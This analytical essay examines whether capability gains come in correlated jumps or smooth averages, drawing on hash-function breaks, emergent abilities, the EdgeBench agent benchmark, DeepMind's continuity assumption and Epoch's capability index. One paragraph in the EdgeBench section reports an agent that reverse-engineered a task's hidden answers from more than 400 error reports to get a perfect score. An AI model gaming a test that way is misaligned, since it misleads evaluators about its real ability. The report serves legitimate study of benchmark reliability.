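The variance formula from the opening section can turn shared structure into a number. Suppose the gains on N problems have an average correlation r. The effective number of independent problems is how many wholly unrelated problems would give an average that varies just as much:

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

Suppose six of twelve problems are hash functions with a common design, and the other six are unrelated to them and to each other. If the six hash functions always move together, 15 of the 66 pairs have correlation 1 and the other 51 have correlation 0. The average correlation is 15/66, or 0.23, and the effective number is 3.4.

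| Twelve problems | Average correlation | Effective number | Standard deviation of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0 | 12 | 0.29s |
| Six variants with correlation 0.5 | 0.11 | 5.3 | 0.43s |
| Six variants that always move together | 0.23 | 3.4 | 0.54s |

The effective number is lower than seven, the count of one family plus six single problems, because the family makes up half of the average. Averaging the six variants first and then counting them as one problem would give seven. If a family whose members always move together makes up a fifth of a collection, the effective number can't exceed 25, however large the collection grows.

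Standard deviations understate the change when jumps are rare. Suppose each of the twelve problems has a 5% chance of breaking in any year. The expected number of breaks is 0.6 a year whether or not the problems are related. If they are all independent, at least one breaks in 46% of years, and six or more break in the same year about once in 90,000 years. If six of them always break together, only 30% of years bring any break, but six or more break in the same year about once in 20 years. Because related problems produce more years without a break, a long quiet record is weak evidence that the problems are independent.

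This example relies on hindsight, since it groups exactly the functions that were broken. In 2003, someone grouping hash functions by ancestry would have included SHA-256 and expected it to be broken too, while someone grouping them by output length would have separated MD5 from SHA-1. The correlation within the family is probably closer to 0.5 than to 1, given how much extra work SHA-0 and SHA-1 needed, but a single episode is too little to estimate it from.

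### Harm followed use more than the count

Counting each broken function equally gives MD4, HAVAL-128, RIPEMD and SHA-0 two thirds of the weight. Few signature systems relied on any of these four by 2004, and SHA-0 had been obsolete since SHA-1 replaced it in 1995. MD5 and SHA-1 were in use almost everywhere, so an average weighted by use would depend almost entirely on them.

Even that weighting would not account for what each use requires of a hash function. In *SHA-1 Broken*, Schneier judged that SHA-1 was no longer fit for digital signatures, but noted that the attack did not affect HMAC, a way to authenticate messages with a secret key, because HMAC does not depend on collisions being hard to find. Similarly, Windows stored passwords as MD4 hashes, and finding two arbitrary files that collide does not help an attacker recover a password.

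The clearest harm came through MD5, which was widely used in signatures and took little computation to attack. In March 2005 researchers used Wang's technique to make two digital certificates with different keys and identical signatures. At first both certificates had to carry the same name, but a later method removed this limit. In 2012, eight years after the weakness became public, analysts found Flame, espionage software whose makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that Windows accepted as Microsoft's. SHA-1 was at least as widespread, but attacking it took more computation, so its users had longer to replace it. Most browsers were already rejecting SHA-1 certificates when the first real collision appeared in 2017.

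They could move because SHA-2 was available and still unbroken. SHA-2 was also a descendant of MD4, so NIST did not want to depend on it alone. NIST opened a competition for another standard in 2007 and in 2012 chose Keccak, now SHA-3, which has a different internal design.

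## Skills in language models: sudden one by one, smooth on average

The hash functions broken in 2004 and 2005 were separate designs with a common ancestor. A language model's skills have far more in common, because one network learns them all in one training process. If shared causes produce correlated jumps, language models should be a good place to find such jumps. But early observations found that individual skills appeared abruptly while the broadest measure of performance improved smoothly, which seemed to be evidence against correlated jumps.

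Researchers call that measure the loss. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, averaged over a large body of text. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. As developers increase size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

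### Smooth loss and abrupt arithmetic

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted this regularity with three skills that did not follow it.

| Skill and model family | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
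| Writing short programs, a Google family | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

These models are long out of date, and three-digit addition no longer distinguishes leading models. Ganguli and colleagues' explanation has held up better. The loss is an average over all the text, and any one skill matters for only a tiny fraction of that text, so the skill can change quickly without changing the average much. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

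The table makes the changes look somewhat sharper than they were. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so performance on addition could have improved gradually over that thirteenfold increase in size. The programming score rose by seven percentage points, which is abrupt only compared with the very small gains before it.

### What the scoring contributes

Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues coined the term "emergent ability" for a skill on which smaller models score near chance and models beyond some scale score well above it. Many people took such abilities as evidence that nobody could forecast what a larger model would do. The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

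Suppose that an answer takes k steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that errors on different steps are independent. An exact-match score gives credit only if every step is right, so its expected value is p^k. For k = 20:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 0.01 |
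| 0.90 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement, but it adds only one percentage point to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70 points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

The GPT-3 addition scores look much less abrupt after the same conversion. If the answer has four digits with independent errors, a score below 1% implies a per-digit accuracy below 0.32, 8% implies 0.53, and 80% implies 0.95. The ability improved a good deal over that range, but it was already improving while the exact-match score was near zero.

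SIKE's security depended on the same multiplication, and attackers broke it once they could test each step separately. Giving partial credit on a benchmark similarly shows progress that all-or-nothing scoring hides.

The formula exaggerates how suddenly the score rises when errors cluster in the same questions. If a model gets every step right on 90% of questions and every step wrong on the other 10%, its exact-match score at p = 0.90 is 0.90, not the 0.12 the formula gives, and the score rises in proportion to p.

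A test can also miss an improvement because it has too few questions. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a success rate of one in a thousand and a model with a rate of one in a million will both usually score zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that Hu and colleagues devised to measure very small success rates. It lets them use smaller models to predict success on individual problems.

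This reply weakens the claim that the jump was unpredictable more than the claim that it matters. For a user who needs all 20 steps of a calculation to be right, the tool still goes from usually failing to usually working. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task. For example, partial credit for recovering most of a cryptographic key is meaningful only if the cryptanalyst can get the rest with little further work.

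### Jumps that remain

An MMLU answer is a single letter, so multiplying the chances of getting each step right cannot explain Gopher's jump. Accuracy could still mislead, because it records only whether an answer is right, not how much probability the model gave to the correct letter.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, checked this on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They plotted the performance of models saved during training against the loss on training text. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and a perfect one scores 0. All three measures,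 including the two continuous ones, stayed roughly flat until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where scores still jump after the metric is changed, including arithmetic with remainders, questions about the chemical elements and transcription into the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, in which several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training.

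A jump between model sizes is different from a jump during one training run. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a difference between two sizes could be partly luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much luck was involved by training many copies of each model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the data.

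In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers backwards, with hints marking each digit's position, which makes the task easier to learn. The researchers trained 200 copies at each network size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for copies that had learned a general method and one for the rest. As network size increased, the share of copies scoring above 20% rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from the lower cluster to the upper one at a particular size.

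A series with only one model at each size can mislead. As a simplified example, suppose that each trained copy of a model scores either 90% or 0%, and that the chance of scoring 90% is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 at three successive sizes. The average score over many copies rises steadily, from 27% to 45% to 63%. But someone who trains one copy at each size might see 0%, 0% and 90%, and report a breakthrough at the third size.

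The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. So for this task each copy really had either learned the method or failed to, and only the odds of learning it changed smoothly with size. The first successful copies did appear suddenly, when the network reached three layers or, in a second series, two attention heads (parallel units within a layer). These sizes were well below those at which most copies succeeded.

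They then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch dozens of times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, some copies stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. All 80 copies of a model three times larger did so with 10%. The loss on the training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster.

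This experiment contains a small correlated jump. Credit for every MMLU question depends on one narrow skill, answering with a valid letter. Someone who counted the test's 57 subjects, from law to physics, as separate tasks would therefore see their scores rise from zero together. That rise would not itself be a gain in knowledge, and most of these copies showed little such gain. The clusters also come from small or partly reset models, since nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times to see whether its skills depend on luck in the same way.

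### Adding up sudden skills

Even if every skill arrives suddenly, the loss can still follow a smooth power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, using three assumptions. The first is that what a network learns consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. The second is that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The third is that how often a skill is useful falls as a power of its rank, much as the most common words account for a large share of any text.

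Number the skills in order of use. A randomly chosen prediction needs skill k with probability

p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the loss on a prediction be b when the network lacks the necessary skill and a lower value, a, when it has it. Once the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is a plus (b − a) times the total use of all the skills it still lacks:

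L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

For large n, an integral gives a good approximation to the sum, and the result is

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

The loss above its floor, *a*, therefore falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, so the loss above the floor also follows a power law in size.

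With α = 1, use is proportional to 1/k², and the numbers are easy to follow:

| Skills learned | Share of use of the latest skill | Share of use still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.061% |

Learning the first skill causes an obvious jump because it removes 61% of the avoidable loss. The hundredth skill is learned just as suddenly, but it removes only 0.006% of the original avoidable loss, or about 1% of what remained. From then on, each step is too small to see and the curve looks smooth. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, the hundredth requires 10,000 times as much training text as the first.

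In language, use is less concentrated in the most common skills than in this example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 across six openly available language models from the Pythia family. With that exponent, the formula implies that the most common skill accounts for about 8% of all use, and that a network has to learn ten times as many skills to cut the avoidable loss by 17%.

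They first tested the mechanism on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. Each subtask went from unlearned to learned over a narrow range of network size or training data, while the average loss followed the predicted power law.

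Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) have since measured this smoothing in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. With 64 subtasks of a similar kind, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median subtask. More frequent subtasks tended to be learned first.

Their second experiment matters more for correlated jumps. Each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one shared by all the tasks, and the answer was 1 unless both parities were 1. A network that has learned only a task's own parity can determine the answer half the time and does no better than chance the other half, so its average loss is half a bit. On one task that Minniti and colleagues tracked, the loss levelled off very close to half a bit, then fell again once the network learned the shared parity. Under this design, when the network learns the shared parity, it should complete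 every task whose own parity it has already learned. This can't happen in the original model, where the skills are independent.

It is much less certain that language models learn this way. Michaud and colleagues looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. It dropped at a single size for a few tokens but improved at several sizes for most. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise of the kind that Zhao and colleagues found.

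They also looked for the skills directly, by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups for which a small model seemed to use the same internal machinery. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The difference is within their estimated error of at least 0.2, but many other theories would also fit within an error that large. Their theory is best read as a proof that a smooth loss does not rule out sudden skills, with some suggestive evidence that language works this way.

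In this model, a smooth loss curve also gives limited reassurance, because the loss weights each skill by how often it helps predict ordinary text. Attacking ciphers rarely helps, so a language model could become good at it while its loss barely changed. A benchmark average usually weights tasks equally, so a rare skill with its own test would show up there.

### EdgeBench: agents working for twelve hours

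The smoothing also appears when a fully trained model works on a problem. An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and carry on without a person directing each step. In July 2026 ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, published *EdgeBench*, which tracks agents over about 38,000 hours on 134 tasks.

The tasks cover science and machine learning (39), software engineering (36), combinatorial optimization (19), professional work such as finance and law (19), formal mathematical proofs (13) and games (8). The group estimated that human experts would need 57 hours for an average task and 320 for the longest. It chose tasks that no current agent could complete perfectly. Agents could test their work freely in their own workspace and submit it to a separate judge, which ran hidden tests and returned feedback. The judge also scored snapshots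 at fixed intervals without showing the agents the results.

Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over. Their average scores out of 100 were:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

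On single tasks, some curves rose gradually, while others stayed flat for hours and then rose sharply. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal from raw detector data. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Between the fourth and fifth hours, it found a better way to calibrate the masses of the two black holes, and one component of the score rose from 64 to 89. That component made up 30% of the total score, so the improvement added about seven points. Over the whole run, the total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

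Averaged over all 134 tasks, the jumps disappear. The ByteDance group fitted each model's average with a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If β is 1, the score reaches three quarters of the ceiling at three times t_mid. R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for all five models. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the later scores to within one point on average. In longer runs, with 80 tasks over 28 hours and 18 tasks over 72 hours, R² was at least 0.993.

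The error of the fit fell steadily as the group averaged over more tasks, from one up to all 134. The variance formula from the opening section predicts this if the surprises on different tasks are unrelated. Averaging over all 134 tasks should then shrink the typical surprise by a factor of nearly 12.

The high R² overstates how much the fit shows. Each score is the best so far, so it can never fall, and the averages hide every setback. Three other S-shaped curves also fitted almost as well, with a typical error of 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid, and a straight line against the logarithm of time missed by only 0.72. The data strongly support a smooth, flattening average but barely favour one formula for it. The group accepts this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism behind it.

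A score can also jump because an agent exploits a flaw in the benchmark. While the group was developing the benchmark, one agent worked out the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics problem from the error reports on more than 400 submissions. It then submitted those answers as a table and scored a perfect 1.000. The best attempt that used physics scored 0.165. The group revised or dropped the tasks where it found such problems.

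### When the average should stay smooth

The proposed mechanism treats a task as many small parts that each earn some of the score, such as tests to pass or lemmas to prove. Completing one part makes some of the others easier. For example, once a program runs, the agent can find its remaining bugs. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to gain. If x is the completed share, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). If each further level of difficulty also multiplies the amount of searching required, this rate applies per unit of the logarithm of time, which produces the log-sigmoid.

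There is some evidence that agents build on their earlier work. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 after 12 continuous hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour attempts.

*EdgeBench* includes a theorem that the average over many tasks approaches a single log-sigmoid under certain conditions. The theorem also assumes that tasks start close to their expected curves. The other main assumptions, including those the group uses to justify the ceiling and the logarithmic clock, can each fail in a recognizable way:

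| Assumption | How it can fail | What happens to the average |
|---|---|---|
| No large pieces of score dominate | A few heavily weighted tasks or tests | Visible jumps, or large differences between runs |
| The amount completed matters, but not which parts | Bottlenecks and chains of prerequisites | Plateaus, a late take-off or several waves |
| Tasks reach their midpoints at about the same time | Widely dispersed midpoints | Perhaps still S-shaped, but not a log-sigmoid |
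| Tasks progress at similar speeds | Some kinds of task are much faster | The fitted speed reflects the mix of tasks |
| The ceiling is fixed | Longer runs bring new solutions within reach | The fitted ceiling is only temporary |
| Difficulty grows by a constant factor per level | Fixed delays, deadlines or daily updates | A different clock fits better |

Dispersed midpoints matter even when each task is well behaved on its own. Suppose half the tasks are finished and half have not started. The average is 0.5, where the formula predicts the fastest growth, but no task is improving.

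The first condition in the table is stricter than it looks. The theorem requires the size of each task's departure from its own smooth curve, averaged over all tasks, to shrink to zero. Because only size counts, a task running ahead cannot cancel one that lags behind, so nearly every task must itself be close to smooth. Curves with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs don't meet this condition. Their average is smooth because unrelated jumps cancel out, which can be explained without the theory about pieces of score that unlock each other.

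EdgeBench's design largely keeps the jumps unrelated. Each run takes place in its own sealed workspace, so a discovery on one task cannot help an agent with another. The curves also show the progress of a fixed model within a run. Between model generations, however, the same changes in training affect performance on all 134 tasks at once, so the gains could easily be correlated.

The group separately compared model generations on 18 tasks where different models made similar first attempts, measuring how many points each model gained in two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a line through the two best models at each date implies a doubling roughly every three months. With so few tasks and only a handful of leading releases, steady doubling is hard to distinguish from two or three large steps.

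## Benchmark records of 2025 and 2026 against an index of many benchmarks

*EdgeBench* could not settle whether replacing an old model with a new one brings sudden gains on many tasks together. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume "approximate continuity", that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps.

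The assumption is about how capability grows with inputs rather than with time. It would still hold if AI systems took over AI research and did a year's work in a month, even if capability rose sharply in that month. DeepMind's safety plan depends on this assumption, because the plan is to test safeguards on current systems and prepare only for abilities a few steps away. The plan can still work if surprises are rare and narrow, as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. Shah and colleagues expect a narrow jump to do limited harm, because the model's weaker abilities would still hold it back in any complex scheme.

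They argue that when thousands of researchers work on one goal, the work divides into many subproblems. If every subproblem must be solved, the unsolved ones become bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions. They expect these contributions to be "at least partially decorrelated", which would reduce the variance of the total. This argument follows the variance formula in the opening section, and even a modest correlation between the contributions would undermine it.

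Shah and colleagues also cite Grace's count of historical discontinuities and several studies of language models. Owen (2024) extrapolated results on two broad test collections across a tenfold increase in training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. This is weak support because an error that large could hide a jump that any user would notice. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. But Shah and colleagues concede that many academic studies vary the scale and keep the surrounding method fixed, so these studies provide little evidence about what a new technique might do.

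Scores on single tasks rise less smoothly. Most of the jumps found in the literature were no larger than 50 percentage points, and only a few went from chance to above 90%. These few included GPT-3's jump on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a test that its designers had picked because language models did badly on it. Both jumps came with roughly ten times more training compute, so models trained with intermediate amounts might have shown a gradual rise.

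Shah and colleagues take threshold effects more seriously than any other argument for future jumps. For instance, prompting a model to reason step by step helps only when the model is above a certain size. But they point out that this threshold is where the new method overtakes the old one, and that average results with the new method rise smoothly with scale. They exempt a change of paradigm from their claim that progress will be smooth, which makes the claim safer but less informative.

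### Two tests that fell quickly

The claim is from April 2025, and AI systems have since made large gains on two tests that looked very hard when they were released. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules it must work out. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In July the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model of that name scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026).

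FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, again for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but by June GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

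The early and late FrontierMath Tier 4 scores come from slightly different tests. The tier began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, replaced them with a corrected set of 43. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on sound problems, which would not change the comparison much.

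Both series passed through intermediate scores, so neither breaks the DeepMind rule about single steps. A change of harness came closer to breaking it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day and without retraining, 99.9% with an adapter that OpenAI had designed. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, the adapter keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run without it. Shah and colleagues had warned that if outsiders find such a technique, users of a released model get abilities that no safety test has covered.

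### How the index places models on one scale

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones. Its capability index avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) through models tested on several of them. Epoch AI compares the result to chess ratings, where each player and each puzzle has a rating.

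Each model m has an ability C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose ability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The formula is easier to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% about −2.9 and 95% about 2.9. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), so if ability grows steadily, they rise in a straight line while the score follows an S-shaped curve.

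Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes, which changes how much a model must improve to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, an older relative of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 13 index points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs to gain about 35.

The choice of questions explains much of such differences. *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that a test with questions of about equal difficulty is sensitive to small changes in ability, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the difficulty widens that range but makes the result noisier, because there are fewer questions at each level. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also treats a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties, and uses this view to describe coverage gaps, which are ranges of difficulty where a test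 has few questions. A model improving across such a gap gains little until it reaches the next cluster of questions, and its ability may then appear to leap.

Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

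Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. The best score rose in small steps, including 3.2 points with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, 0.8 with Claude Fable 5 in June, and about 4.5 with GPT-6 Astra.

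AI Impacts' method can express these steps as time ahead of schedule. If the schedule starts from the previous record and rises 14 points a year, no new record in 2025 or 2026 came more than about seven weeks early. But small leads can add up. GPT-5.5 Pro was about 14 weeks ahead of a line drawn from GPT-5 Pro, the record holder of October 2025.

The uncertainty in a single score is larger than any of these leads. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to nearly half a year of progress at that rate. Meeting AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would take a jump of 140 points, about twice the distance from LLaMA-7B, a small model of early 2023, to GPT-6 Astra.

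Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared in November 2026. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that they are level on the index.

### Steady ability on a fixed test

A calculation shows how far steady growth can account for the two records. Over fourteen months, the top Tier 4 score rose from 5% to 97.6%, or about 6.6 units of log-odds, while the best index score rose from 147.5 to 167, or about 19.5 points. That is a slope of 0.34 log-odds per index point, steeper than ARC-AGI's. At that slope, a model needs to gain only eight index points to go from 20% to 80%, which takes about seven months at 14 points a year. At the same rate of growth, the same rise on WeirdML would take two and a half years.

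A curve with two free parameters always fits two endpoints, so only the scores in between test the fit. The table applies the same calculation to ARC-AGI-3.

| Test and model | Capability index | Score on the curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4: best model, July 2025 | 147.5 | endpoint | about 5% |
| Tier 4: Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 11% | below 10% |
| Tier 4: GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 70% | about 75% |
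| Tier 4: Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 90% | 88% |
| Tier 4: GPT-6 Astra | 167 | endpoint | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3: Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | endpoint | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3: Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 11% | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6 Astra | 167 | endpoint | 62.7% |

The Tier 4 scores fall within about five points of the curve. Steady improvement can therefore explain how models went from solving almost none of the problems to almost all of them in fourteen months, since the problems span a narrow range of difficulty. No sudden advance in mathematics is needed. The agreement is slightly circular because the index includes FrontierMath results, but they are a small part of its data.

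The endpoints are also less exact than they look. With 43 problems, 97.6% means 42 right, and one more mistake would have cut the total rise from 6.6 units to about 6.0, because log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores fit the curve badly. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly three times what the curve implies, so most of the improvement in log-odds came in the first four months. Some of this could be an artefact of starting at 0.50%, where a small change in score is a large change in log-odds. Developers may also have worked on this kind of puzzle once the test was public, and Epoch AI lists such targeted optimization among the general weaknesses of benchmarks. Or models may have acquired an ability that helps with these puzzles much more than with other tasks. Three scores are too few to separate these explanations, but general ability rising at its usual pace probably doesn't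 fully account for the results.

### Is the index smooth by construction?

The comparison relies heavily on the index, and there is good reason to be suspicious of the index's smoothness. Each benchmark is fitted with its own difficulty and slope, which can hide a jump in ability. Suppose every model up to some date scores near zero on a test and every later model scores near 100%. These scores can be fitted with a very steep slope for the test and a slow rise in ability that happened to pass the test's difficulty around that date. The Tier 4 calculation did roughly this.

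The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Nobody has shown that chess puzzles, science questions and long programming jobs should all follow the same S-shaped curve. A different family of curves could fit the scores about as well while stretching one part of the ability scale and squeezing another. That would turn a straight trend into a bent one. So a rise of 14 points a year is weaker evidence of steady progress than a constant yearly change in, say, the price of a fixed quantity of computing.

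The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions were the same, because the index uses each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions. Counting five variants of SIDH as five broken schemes creates the same problem.

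These features hide a jump on one test much better than a jump on all of them. Epoch fixes the geometric mean of the slopes, so the benchmarks cannot all become steeper at once. The fit also does not use release dates, so it does not keep a new model close to its predecessor. Suppose there are ten equally informative benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2. If a new model gains three units of log-odds on one of them and nothing on the rest, its ability rises by roughly 1.5 points, or less if the fit attributes the unexpected gain to the benchmark. If it gains three units on all ten, its ability rises by 15 points, and the index would clearly show about a year's progress in a single release.

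So the smooth line is reasonable evidence against large correlated jumps in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence against jumps on single tests. The index can still miss a correlated jump of two or three points, which would be within the measurement error. It can also miss a very large jump, because Epoch only includes a model if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that suddenly got nearly everything right would have no index score until someone built harder tests, though people would presumably notice the jump without one.

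A separately built index shows a similar result for the largest recent step. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scores GPT-6 Astra at 53 on its Intelligence Index, six points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The index uses different units from Epoch's, so the two gains can't be compared directly, but neither index shows a jump like the near-completion of Tier 4.

### Correlated scores and simultaneous gains

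An index with one number per model makes sense only if a common factor accounts for much of the variation between models. Ruan and colleagues (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, found evidence of such a factor in eight standard benchmarks across many families of language models. Three principal components, weighted combinations of scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, explained the results well. The first behaved like general competence and rose smoothly with training compute over five orders of magnitude.

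More recent work mostly uses a common factor without testing for one. Epoch's index, for example, assumes a single ability. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organization, Anthropic has adapted its method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The usefulness of a single scale does not show how much it leaves out.

Scores on different tests can be correlated even when the surprises in them are not, as the opening section explained. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year for four years, and eight tests each measure it with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.3. For models released evenly over that period, the shared trend has a variance of 4²/12, or 1.33, and the errors add 0.09. Any two tests then have a correlation of 1.33/1.42, or 0.94, and one common factor accounts for about 94% of the variation. But each surprise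 affects only one test, so r in the variance formula is zero.

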